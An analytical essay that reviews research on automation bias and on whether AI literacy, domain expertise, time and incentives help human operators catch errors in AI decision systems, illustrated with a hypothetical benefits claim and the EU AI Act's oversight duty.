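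The researchers measured AI background with an index from 0 to 1 that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience. Two quiz questions tested knowledge. Familiarity meant how much people had heard or read about AI, and experience meant whether they could program and whether they had used certain applications and recognised them as AI. Familiarity and experience each made up two fifths of the index. Knowledge made up only one fifth because the quiz was so hard that just 25 people in the sample got both questions fully right. The index therefore measures exposure to AI more than understanding of it.

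Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to be wary of it, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to rely on it about as much as was warranted. They based the second prediction on the Dunning-Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill in something to overestimate their ability.

The results roughly fitted this. The estimated chance that someone would change an answer after AI advice was 20% at the lowest level of background, rose to 25%, then fell to 16% at the highest level. For familiarity alone, the chance rose more steeply, from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

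The drop in switching among people with the most AI background is less certain than these figures suggest. The regression coefficients put the peak at an index score of about 0.42, but three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31, so in that model switching rose with background for most of the sample. The raw averages peak earlier, near the mean score of 0.22, so the turning point is uncertain. The coefficients give 16% only for a perfect score of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.9, around the top of the actual range, they give about 19%, almost the same as for people with no background.

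A more basic problem is that the switching rate doesn't measure automation bias. It counts people who drop a wrong answer on good advice together with people who drop a right answer on bad advice. The curve shows that willingness to change answers varied with people's backgrounds. The claim that those in the middle over-relied on the AI is an interpretation of that result.

Horowitz and Kahn come closer to measuring judgement in a supplementary comparison of participants who had done badly in the practice rounds. When these participants changed an answer, they went from wrong to right about 50% of the time if they had little AI background and nearly 70% of the time if they had a lot. This is the study's most encouraging sign that AI knowledge improves oversight, but the comparison leaves out everyone who should have changed an answer and didn't.

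Skill at the task itself made a difference of similar size. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after getting AI advice, compared with 18% for people who got every one right.

The experiment also differed from office work in that its recommendations were right only about half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin on a question with two answers. Anyone who could see the aircraft clearly did best to ignore them. A caseworker who learned to ignore a system that is right in 90 files out of 100 would make more mistakes, unless his own judgement was even more accurate.

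### What the West Point cadets did differently

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer against a guide. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%, but both figures include rounds in which the advice was correct. When the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences such as age and sex.

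The cadets also knew more about AI. They averaged 0.41 on the background index, compared with 0.25 for the public. Kahn and colleagues had reweighted the index so that knowledge counted for a third. About 14% of the cadets got both quiz questions right. These scores alone don't show that this knowledge protected them.

The regression doesn't support that conclusion. Cadets were about 10 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice (coefficient −0.105, standard error 0.039). After controlling for group, people who knew more about AI were no better at resisting its mistakes. The coefficient for AI background was 0.009 (standard error 0.015), which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and, if anything, in the direction of following wrong advice more often. Practice scores didn't predict resistance either.

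This doesn't prove that AI knowledge is useless. The model used 870 decisions, too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction. It also fitted a straight line, so it could have missed the rise and fall that Horowitz and Kahn had predicted. But the cadets' advantage isn't evidence that AI knowledge helps, because the measure of AI knowledge in the same model explains none of it.

Comparing the cadets with the public can't show what did make the difference, because the two groups differed in several ways. Cadets have military training, and West Point teaches all of them something about working with AI. But the academy also selected them, they are American while the public sample came from nine countries, and 72% of them were men, compared with 43% of the public. They were also better at the task before they received any advice, with 77% accuracy in practice against the public's 52%.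 The 45% of invited cadets who took part, for a little course credit, may have been more motivated than the rest. The cadets also took the test three years later than the public, when AI was much more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues adjust for some of these differences and argue that the three years matter little, because recognising an aircraft takes no technical knowledge. They accept that they cannot show that training caused the result, which would require testing cadets before and after the training or giving it to some of them at random.

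It is also unclear whether the cadets were better at accepting *good* advice. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% of rounds for cadets and 45.1% for the public. But the number of rounds they counted matches the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the rejections appear to include people who had nothing to change because their answer already matched the advice. If so, the figures are a poor measure of under-reliance.

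The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. The young people in the public sample changed theirs about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Paying attention to whether a system has been tested seems sensible and would be useful in a benefits office, but it could not help in this experiment because the description had no connection with whether the advice was right.

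### Misjudging oneself

An operator who disagrees with a system has to decide which of them is more likely to be wrong. He can know a lot about the system and still choose badly because he misjudges his own ability.

Using AI may make it harder to tell how well people can judge its advice. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) summarises two experiments in which Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave 246 and 452 participants logic problems of the kind used for admission to American law schools. In the first experiment, people who had help from a language model scored about 3 points above the usual level but overestimated their own scores by about 4 points. The weakest performers normally overrate themselves the most, but this pattern weakened or disappeared when people used AI.

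These participants used a chatbot to solve problems, which is different from approving or rejecting a risk score. But if something similar happens in offices, managers cannot assume that the staff who get the best results with AI are also the best at recognizing their own mistakes.

Overconfidence is common without AI too. In *Conditional Endorsement*, Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) compared Canadian adults' ratings of their own performance in the OECD's survey of adult skills with their scores. Confidence was only loosely related to measured skill. Among people with equal scores, men and university graduates were more likely to overrate themselves. It is reasonable to prefer graduates as overseers because they read complex texts better on average, but their confidence that they have understood a file is weaker evidence than it looks.

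In a study of how overconfidence affects the use of advice, He and colleagues recruited 249 people online and paid them a bonus for each correct answer. Participants answered difficult logic questions with four possible answers. An AI system then offered advice, which was right on four of every six questions. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right.

People who overrated themselves ended up with 45% of their answers correct, compared with 61% for those who judged themselves accurately and 72% for those who underrated themselves. When overraters disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 32% of the time, while accurate self-judges switched 53% of the time. This left the overraters further behind the AI, which was right 67% of the time. But they also gave up correct answers more often than people who underrated themselves. When they had started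 with the right answer and the AI was wrong, overraters kept their answer only 27% of the time on average, compared with 67% for underraters.

Part of this result follows from how overrating is measured. If two people both guess that they got four questions right, the one who got two right counts as overrating herself, while the one who got all six right counts as underrating himself. Low scorers therefore tend to end up in the overrating group whatever they believe about their abilities, which helps explain why that group scored badly. The experiment shows that overrating oneself and using advice poorly go together, but it provides much less evidence about whether the first causes the second.

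A little confidence may even be useful, because a caseworker with no confidence in his own reading of the wage records has little reason to open them. Koch also describes a survey by Lee and colleagues of 319 knowledge workers, in which people who trusted AI more reported putting less effort into critical thinking, while people who were more confident in their own abilities did more to evaluate the AI's output.

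### What training changes

The people in these comparisons already differed in how much they knew about AI, so other differences between them could explain the results. Training studies can reduce this problem because the researchers decide who is taught what.

Half of the participants in He and colleagues' study received a tutorial between their first six questions and their last six. It had four more questions, two of them with misleading AI advice. After each one, participants saw the correct answer and, if they had answered incorrectly, an explanation of why their choice was wrong. The tutorial was meant to show people the limits of their own reasoning as well as the AI's.

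The tutorial seemed to help people judge their own performance. Among the 87 people who had misjudged their first score and then took the tutorial, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. How their use of advice changed depended on whether they had overestimated or underestimated that first score.

| Average result | Overrated themselves: before | After | Underrated themselves: before | After |
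|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 46% | 51% | 73% | 55% |
| Started wrong, switched to correct advice | 24% | 36% | 68% | 45% |
| Started right, resisted wrong advice | 29% | 52% | 72% | 30% |

The tutorial appeared to help overconfident participants and harm modest ones, but the statistical evidence is strong only for the harm. None of the gains met the strict significance threshold that He and colleagues had set because they were testing several hypotheses, and the rise in correct answers would have missed the usual threshold too.

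He and colleagues suggest that people who had underrated themselves may have learned that they were good at the task and then started to feel superior to the AI. That explanation doesn't fit the last row of the table very well. People who felt superior should have kept their own answers, yet they abandoned correct answers for wrong advice far more often than before.

Luck may explain more, because six questions make a short test. Someone who does unusually well by chance is likely to count as having underrated himself, and his score will probably fall on the next six questions. The opposite is likely for someone who does unusually badly. This regression to the mean would produce both the apparent harm and the apparent help even if the tutorial had no effect on how people used advice. The before-and-after tests covered only people who took the tutorial, so they can't rule this out. When He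 and colleagues compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who didn't, they found no significant difference on the last six questions. They think the help and the harm cancelled out, but a tutorial that had no effect on people's use of advice would have given the same result.

Other lessons have been about AI itself. In earlier work described by He and colleagues, Chiang and Yin gave people a brief session on how a machine-learning model can perform worse on some data than on other data. The session reduced over-reliance in cases unlike the ones the model had learned from. It was notably specific about where to be suspicious, and a caseworker could use the equivalent, such as a warning to check the wage records of anyone who has changed employers this year. More broadly, Chiang and Yin concluded only that tutorials in a suitable form can help some people.

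*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent experiment in a French middle school. Pupils attended a two-hour workshop on how language models work, why they make mistakes, and how to check and improve prompts. Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 others solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Unknown to the pupils, half of the suggestions left out information the chatbot needed.

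The workshop pupils accepted 51.5% of the incomplete suggestions, compared with 66.7% in the other group. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for the other group. They also distinguished more sharply between good and poor suggestions when judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final marks were slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

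The workshop made pupils question the machine more often, but the evidence that it made them better at telling good suggestions from bad ones is weaker. Pupils who attended also accepted slightly fewer of the *complete* suggestions than the others did (74.4% against 79.2%), though that gap could easily be due to chance. Clerc and colleagues calculated a *d′* of 0.53 for the workshop group and 0.28 for the others, a difference that could also be due to chance. Both are far below the 2.9 of the imaginary Ines.

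The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in science ability from the start. Another 27 pupils attended but missed the test, and nobody knows how they would have done. The test took place two days after the workshop, so it did not measure what pupils would remember in a year. Clerc and colleagues cite a school study with a contrary result, Puppart and Aru's (2025) *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*.

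Before the test, the French pupils filled in a questionnaire about AI, including whether they knew ChatGPT's limits and found its answers reliable. Their replies had practically no correlation with their final marks (0.01) and didn't reliably predict how they handled the chatbot. The questionnaire had not been validated for that age group, so a better one might predict more. But a benefits office that judged its AI course by asking staff whether they now felt competent could easily get very positive replies from people who accept as many wrong scores as before. The amended Article 4 requires support for AI literacy but no particular level of it, so the office has little reason to look further. It would learn more by slipping some files with known errors into the caseworkers' queue, along with plenty of correct ones, and counting both the errors they caught and the correct results they wrongly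 changed.

### Digital skills are mostly missing from the evidence

Most of these studies measured knowledge of AI, attitudes to it or education, rather than general digital skills. Their results therefore can't show whether people with better digital skills are better judges of AI advice.

The experience part of Horowitz and Kahn's index comes closest to measuring digital skills. It covered programming and everyday applications such as translation websites and digital assistants. The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least experience, rose to 25% at intermediate levels, and fell to 18% for those with the most. Switching may not be a good measure of judgement, and it did not change steadily with experience. In the same analysis, more educated people changed their answers slightly more often, which is a reason not to assume that schooling simply protects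 against over-reliance.

These results also make it risky for policymakers to treat one kind of skill as a substitute for another. A government that raised the share of people with basic digital skills to 80% could not claim on this evidence that more people would catch a system's errors. Neither could an employer who replaced a course on the office's software with one on machine learning.

Digital skills could still matter for looking up information, which the aircraft and logic experiments did not test. The researchers gave participants all the material they needed, either a picture of an aircraft or a paragraph of text. Marta's caseworker sees only a flag and an income figure on his screen. To find the double entry, he must open the wage records in another part of the software and compare two reports. A caseworker who finds the software confusing might not do this, however well he understands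 automation bias. To test this, researchers could randomly assign caseworkers to training in either the records system or how AI fails, then compare how many errors each group caught and how many correct results it wrongly changed.

Such a trial would need real caseworkers, who rarely take part in this research. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used lay people or online crowd workers, and in nearly half of them the tasks were unrelated to what the participants knew. Someone who has never handled a benefits claim has no subject knowledge to use in challenging a wrong score.

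## Whether trained professionals catch a system's errors at work

Marta's caseworker differs from the volunteers in most of these experiments because checking claims is his job. Article 26(2) of the AI Act relies on that difference when it leaves operators to correct a system that goes wrong. To do that, he has to look at something besides the score, recognise from it that the score is wrong, and then act on what he has seen:

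P(corrects) = P(looks) × P(recognises, having looked) × P(acts, having recognised)

Domain expertise mainly helps professionals recognize errors. For example, a caseworker who knows which wages count can see that two reports describe the same payment. AI literacy can also help caseworkers recognize errors, and it may give them a reason to check for them. But whether they check also depends on how much time they have, and whether they act on an error depends on their authority and on what their managers reward.

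In a hypothetical office, a caseworker checks the evidence behind the score in 20% of the files the system scored wrongly, recognises 60% of the errors in the files he checks, and acts on half of those he recognises. He therefore corrects 6% of the errors. A course that raised recognition to 90% would increase this to 9%, while enough time to check 80% of the files would increase it to 24% without any course. An office could therefore employ excellent caseworkers and still correct very few errors.

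### Radiologists and planted errors

Radiology has some of the clearest measurements, because researchers can plant errors in the advice and count how many doctors accept them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a BI-RADS category, part of a standard system that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists believed a new AI product was suggesting the categories, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the AI a good reputation, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

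| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when advice was right | Correct when advice was wrong | Correct over the 40 images (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The group sizes come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to the release. Experience made a large difference when the advice was wrong but almost none when it was right.

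The last column is a rough calculation that applies each group's averages to the 40 images. Someone who accepted every suggestion would have scored 70%. Only the very experienced radiologists beat that, by about half an image in 40. All three groups also rejected nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions, so relying on their expertise lost them some right answers as well as gaining them others.

Not every mistake in the fourth column is over-reliance, because BI-RADS has several categories and a radiologist could reject the suggestion and still pick the wrong one. The figures compare images with good advice to images with bad advice, so they don't show how the same radiologists would have rated those 12 images unaided. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, praises the experiment's design but warns against applying its numbers directly to hospitals, because the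 system was simulated and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes another experiment, in which nine readers assessed 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable when working alone but only 23% when they saw the false finding. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Nine people split between three levels of experience is a very small sample, so the unchanged rate in the last group may partly reflect who happened to be in it.

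Very experienced radiologists thus lost a lot of accuracy in one experiment and none in the other. The kind of error may partly explain the difference. The aneurysm result concerns false alarms, which an expert can dismiss after looking at the marked spot. Dratsch and colleagues also found that experience helped against false alarms. On their measure of how strongly readers followed a suggestion that was too high, inexperienced radiologists averaged 4.0 and very experienced ones 1.2.

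When a system misses something, it doesn't show the reader where to look. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a report from the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study that tracked radiologists' eyes. When the AI missed a cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%. They also spent less time looking at those cases, which suggests that the lack of a flag affected where they searched as well as how they judged what they saw.

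Marta's red flag is a false alarm, so the caseworker can at least see which figure to check. That error is easier to catch than one where the system never marks an applicant as needing extra help they are entitled to.

Professionals may recognise an error and still not act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents (doctors still training in the specialty) read breast images alongside wrong risk estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's care plan to follow the estimate. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in only 4.3% of evaluations. The study describes following the estimate in this way as giving up autonomy at the point of decision. A kinder reading is that a risk estimate should count for more in deciding on a biopsy than in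 describing an image. Either way, the patient gets the wrong treatment, and a test of whether the residents could read the image would have missed the problem.

### Professionals who knew about the bias

In the summer of 2023, researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether professionals who know exactly how a system is biased can correct for it. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in recruitment or banking in Germany and Italy.

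The researchers had first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of an investment to return to a lender. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these "applicants", with their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

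About a third of the participants decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" system that used both, favouring men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how much weight it gave to each characteristic.

The warning made no detectable difference. Participants followed the generic system as much as the fair one, but neither very closely. Even when a system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This weak influence still changed the outcome. Professionals working alone had favoured women, while those using the generic system discriminated against both women and Italians.

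Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a computer's advice, rather than automation bias. The label fits how seldom people followed the advice, but it could mislead a regulator, because staff can ignore many of a system's recommendations and still let the system's prejudice through in the ones they follow.

Money may have mattered more than knowledge. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either system completely, so anyone who overrode the generic one for the sake of fairness could expect to earn less. In follow-up interviews with 13 volunteers, participants said they represented their employer's point of view, and they showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer instructions on when to override, and complained that they never found out whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding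 the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

This test was harder than Marta's case because overriding a discriminatory recommendation meant choosing fairness over performance, whereas correcting a double entry only takes the caseworker time. It was also easier in one way because the researchers announced the defect in advance, while no one has told the caseworker that his system counts some wages twice.

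Professionals may also be selective about when they question a system. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition. Explanations of the recommendations had no effect on their trust.

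Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, cited by Gaudeul and colleagues, found something similar in two experiments on predictions of teachers' performance. People showed no sign of deferring more to an algorithm than to a human expert who made the same predictions. In the second experiment, however, people were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. People may still have relied too much on both, but the results suggest that replacing the algorithm with a human expert would not have solved the problem.

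A caseworker who half expects cleaners to understate their income will therefore find Marta's red flag convincing, and may check the wage records only when the system flags someone he would have trusted. His experience helps applicants if his intuitions about them are sound, but otherwise his errors and the system's will tend to affect the same people.

### Experts doing their own work

The shortage of experts in laboratory studies may make automation bias look worse than it is at work. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations, sorting the studies by participants and task. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not.

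Many of the studies that found automation bias hired online crowd workers for tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others recruited people with relevant expertise, such as medical students, but gave them work that was not part of their job. Three had experts do tasks from their own jobs, and these found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no automation bias also used experts on familiar tasks.

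Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the automation bias in earlier research may come from participants who had no reason to try hard. This is plausible, since people paid a small fee per task earn more by finishing quickly. But the comparison covers few studies, and the counts are slightly inconsistent, because the groups they describe contain ten studies in total. The comparison also can't separate expertise from motivation or familiarity, because all three change when a researcher replaces crowd workers with doctors. If motivation explains the difference, a tired caseworker with a target to meet may behave more like a crowd worker than his qualifications suggest.

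The mammography experiment also counts against the reassuring version of this conclusion, because its participants were radiologists working in their own field and they still made serious errors. Their results may differ because ten correct suggestions had led them to trust the system, no patient depended on the answer, and reading images is tiring. Ziadeh and Knoche themselves observe that tasks of this kind can lead people to look only at what the AI has highlighted.

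The evidence suggests that expertise in the subject makes over-reliance less severe, but it doesn't show that having an expert present is enough to catch a system's errors. There is little evidence on what AI literacy adds to domain expertise, because researchers rarely measure the two separately in the same people. Ziadeh and Knoche found that most studies that do report expertise use participants' own ratings of their knowledge.

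The two kinds of knowledge seem to lead people to different evidence. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, domain experts can often decide from the raw data and are less likely to need an explanation for each recommendation, while AI experts ask how developers trained and tested the model. Explanations can also make decisions worse. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Wrong recommendations with limited but easily understood explanations made their choices significantly less accurate. The words "income above the limit" beside Marta's flag are this kind of explanation, because they are clear but give a caseworker no reason to suspect the figure.

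### A child-welfare office that corrected its tool

There is good evidence from real work that operators can catch a faulty system's mistakes. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare service where call workers decided which reports about children needed investigation. A tool gave them a risk score for each report. For a time, it miscalculated some information about families' earlier contact with the service, so the score on the screen differed from the one it should have produced.

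The call workers were good at spotting families whose score was too low, and were more likely to have them investigated. Their suspicions were often right. Of the investigated reports whose displayed score was between 11 and 15 but should have been higher, more than half led to services for the family, compared with 21% of all investigated reports in that period.

The service's overall record also improved a little after it introduced the tool. The share of investigated reports that led to new services rose from 18% to 21%, and the share that investigators connected to an open case rose from 19% to 23%. The share that led to neither fell from 63% to 56%. This doesn't prove that the workers' corrections caused the improvement, since the tool's correct scores may have helped or something else may have changed. The figures cover only families the service investigated, so they can't show how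 many children the workers wrongly left out.

*The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* attributes the corrections to the workers' autonomy and their access to the correct information in other data systems. The workers could also compare the score with their own experience and outside information. None of this required them to understand how the tool worked. A worker who sees a low score beside a long history of earlier reports has a reason to doubt the score, even if she can't explain what a statistical model is.

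Marta's caseworker is in much the same position, since the wage records would show him the double entry. But the call workers routinely used their other sources and decided for themselves whether to investigate. They could also correct a low score by sending someone to find out more. The caseworker has to contradict a refusal on his own, and may have to explain it to a manager.

### Time, authority and incentives

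The Supervisor, the EU's data protection authority for its own institutions, lists twelve assumptions about human oversight that it considers flawed. Some concern the technology, such as the belief that a system will hand control to a person when a case is unusual. Others concern how people and systems work together, such as the beliefs that explanations improve oversight and that a person and a machine will do better together than either would alone. The assumptions that matter most for Article 26(2) are that operators know what to do, are able to do it and have the authority to decide. The Supervisor chose its cases to illustrate these failures, so the cases show how oversight goes wrong but not how often.

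Operators may not know what to do with a system's output because no one has told them what it is for. In the Basque Country, judges and police officers use a tool that estimates the risk of severe violence by a partner. According to the Supervisor, they often lacked the training to interpret its scores and were unsure how to combine them with what else they knew. They had a great deal of domain expertise but lacked practical guidance, such as how much weight to give a high score relative to a victim's own account, or when to set the score aside.

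Even well-trained operators may not have enough time to check a system's decisions. If the caseworker has four hours left for his forty files, he has six minutes for each. If opening and comparing the wage records takes ten minutes, he can check at most 24 files, which leaves no time for the other 16. The Supervisor cites a 2017 paper on aviation which argues that time pressure makes automation bias worse, because people are less likely to look for evidence against an answer they already have. It also notes that organisations usually introduce these systems to make decisions faster. An office that bought its software to save staff time will be reluctant to spend that time on checking.

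Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. The rules allowed advisers to change a jobseeker's category, but in practice they seldom could. The Supervisor reports that advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear guidelines on when to override the algorithm, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

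Australia's Robodebt scheme is a clearer example of incentives, rather than a lack of skill, undermining review. Between 2016 and 2019, it compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records, and discrepancies often led to a debt notice. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. In the Supervisor's account, they could in theory override the system and understood enough to do so, but many processed notices without a proper review because performance targets rewarded the number they issued. More training would have done little to change this.

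This is close to Marta's case, where the caseworker's office presumably counts closed files. If he wrongly confirms her refusal, she may never challenge it and nothing happens to him, but if he wrongly overrides it, an auditor may ask why he paid someone the system had flagged. A careful person would therefore learn to agree with the system, however much he knew about its defects. The Supervisor likewise observes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it turns out to have been right.

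### Skills that fade

The caseworker's competence may also change once he starts using the system. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by Lisanne Bainbridge that the Supervisor quotes at length, describes the problem. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that the machine is doing it well.

In July 2026, the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* extended this into an argument about lost skill. People keep their expertise by practising, but the system now does the work they would have practised on. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts that an AI drafted may become less able to notice what a contract has left out. On this view, a better system makes oversight weaker, because the organisation hands over more of the work and the overseer gets less practice.

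The argument is sensible, but the article gives no measurements of people losing skill in this way. Its most striking number comes from flight simulators, where professional pilots had error rates of around 55% in situations where they could have checked the information they needed. The pilots knew how to fly but failed to check, which is a problem of attention and trust that practice without the autopilot might not fix.

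The mammography results give a stronger reason to worry about people who never acquire the skill. The radiologists who best resisted wrong advice had read images for more than 15 years on average, presumably much of that time without AI. New radiologists who spend those years confirming an AI's suggestions may reach the same seniority but be worse at resisting wrong advice. No one can test this properly until a generation of radiologists has trained that way.

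For now, the article's proposed remedy is easy enough to try. Pilots regularly fly without the autopilot, and a benefits office could similarly have each caseworker decide some claims every month before seeing the score. This would keep caseworkers familiar with the wage rules and show the office how each one judges claims unaided.

### Whether oversight rules excuse bad systems

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy whom the Supervisor also cites, drew a more radical conclusion in 2022. He argued that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can make things worse by legitimising flawed systems. The argument runs roughly as follows:

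1. Governments allow the use of risky algorithms on the condition that a person oversees them.
2. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight that these rules expect.
3. The rules nevertheless make the algorithms look safe, and let agencies and software companies blame the operator when something goes wrong.
4. Oversight rules therefore help flawed systems into use without fixing what is wrong with them.

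Green instead proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works.

The second premise is the easiest to test. It is too strong if it means that oversight cannot work, since the child-welfare workers caught errors in a live system and experienced readers dismissed false aneurysms. But Green's argument depends only on the weaker claim that agencies cannot assume oversight will work, and the evidence for that is strong. The Polish and Australian systems both had people who were officially in a position to intervene.

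The third premise is partly about blame, and the anthropologist Madeleine Elish supports Green on this point. She calls operators "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a failure, as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash, and so protect the technology's reputation. Marta's caseworker would be an obvious candidate. He confirmed the refusal and his name is on the file, so few people would ask why the company's software had read one payment as two.

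It is harder to establish whether oversight rules increase the use of bad systems. A government that wanted to save money on benefits checks might have bought the software without an oversight rule, in which case the rule did not cause the harm and may have prevented some of it. Evidence for Green's claim would be cases in which an agency used a system it would otherwise have rejected or repaired, because it relied on its staff to catch the errors. The Supervisor thinks this is a real danger and warns that organisations may put off testing because they expect human checks to find the defects. It still keeps oversight as one of several safeguards, and says that oversight should complement a sound system instead of compensating for a poor one.

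Another reply is that Marta would be worse off without the caseworker. If he catches even 5% of wrong refusals, some people get their rent paid who otherwise would not. Green can accept this and still object to how the office uses the caseworker. A safeguard that catches 5% of errors is worth having if everyone knows its limits, but it becomes dangerous when the office, the legislature and the courts treat it as though it caught nearly all errors and relax other protections as a result.

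### When the assumption holds

Sterz and colleagues (2024), whose work the Supervisor builds on, set out four conditions for effective oversight. The operator must be able to intervene, have the information needed to judge the output, have the agency to override it, and have intentions that suit the role. In the experiments and cases, these conditions are harder to meet than they sound.

The information used to check the system has to come from outside it. A longer explanation of Marta's score would repeat the inflated income, whereas the wage records can show that this figure is wrong. Caseworkers also need to be able to reach the information quickly, so displaying the two wage reports beside the flag might help them more than a day's training on automation bias. Outside information is much harder to get for judgements with no record to check, such as whether someone will make a good employee,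 so there is less reason to trust the operator to correct the system in those cases.

The operator then needs enough domain expertise for his overrides to remove more errors than they add. He can't tell by himself whether they do, so the office would have to tell him which of his decisions a reviewer later reversed. This would reveal only the mistakes that someone challenged, unless the office also checked some of the unchallenged decisions.

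A caseworker's ability to act on his own judgment depends on what happens after he overrides the score. If he needs a signature each time he overrides it but none when he agrees, agreeing will always be quicker. The office could remove the signature or require a short reason for both choices. It could also stop appraising him on closed files alone, and treat a wrongful refusal as seriously as a wrongful payment.

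Article 26(2) covers some of this by requiring "authority" and "necessary support", but it does not mention incentives. An office could therefore employ a knowledgeable caseworker, train him and give him full power to overrule the score, but still base his bonus on the number of files he closes.

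## Who notices that a decision was automated

Once the caseworker has confirmed the refusal, it will be corrected only if Marta challenges it, and the letter she receives looks just like one he would have sent after adding up her wages himself. She can ask for a review without suspecting that a computer was involved, but the legal rights specific to automated decisions help her only if she does suspect it.

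People usually learn the result of an automated score from another person. A bank adviser may say only that an application didn't meet the lender's criteria. A recruiter may thank all the applicants, including those whose CVs she never opened because software ranked them too low. Asking directly may not help, because a caseworker could truthfully tell a claimant that he made the decision himself, even if he relied on a score.

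Algorithms on the internet are easier to notice. Cotter and Reisdorf (2020), in *Algorithmic Knowledge Gaps*, describe them as "experience technologies", which people learn to understand by using them. Someone who looks at a pair of boots sees boots advertised all week, and two friends who compare their news feeds find different posts. Marta, by contrast, gets one decision about one claim. She can't resubmit the form with an employer left out to see whether the decision changes, and she never sees her neighbour's file to compare it with her own.

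### Aware of AI, unaware of the score

Nearly everyone online in Britain has heard of AI, according to the government's tracker survey, *Public attitudes to data and AI*. Far fewer know that it assesses people for benefits or loans. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. Its sample came from a randomly recruited panel and included extra people with low incomes or weak digital skills, whom surveys often miss.

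Of those questioned, 93% had heard of driverless cars, though hardly anyone in Britain had ridden in one, and 90% had heard of facial recognition in policing. Only 24% had heard of AI that estimates whether someone will repay a loan, and 18% had heard of AI that assesses eligibility for benefits, although such systems were already in use on people's claims.

Digital skills can't be protecting many people at this step, because only 18% of the public knew about the benefits systems. Even if half the population had good digital skills and everyone who knew about the systems belonged to that half, 64% of the skilled people would not know. Claimants may be better informed than the general public, but a claimant who has heard of such systems still doesn't know from that alone whether one scored her. The chances of noticing in the earlier invented example, 80% for skilled applicants and 40% for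 unskilled ones, therefore look much too high for a benefits decision that comes without a notice.

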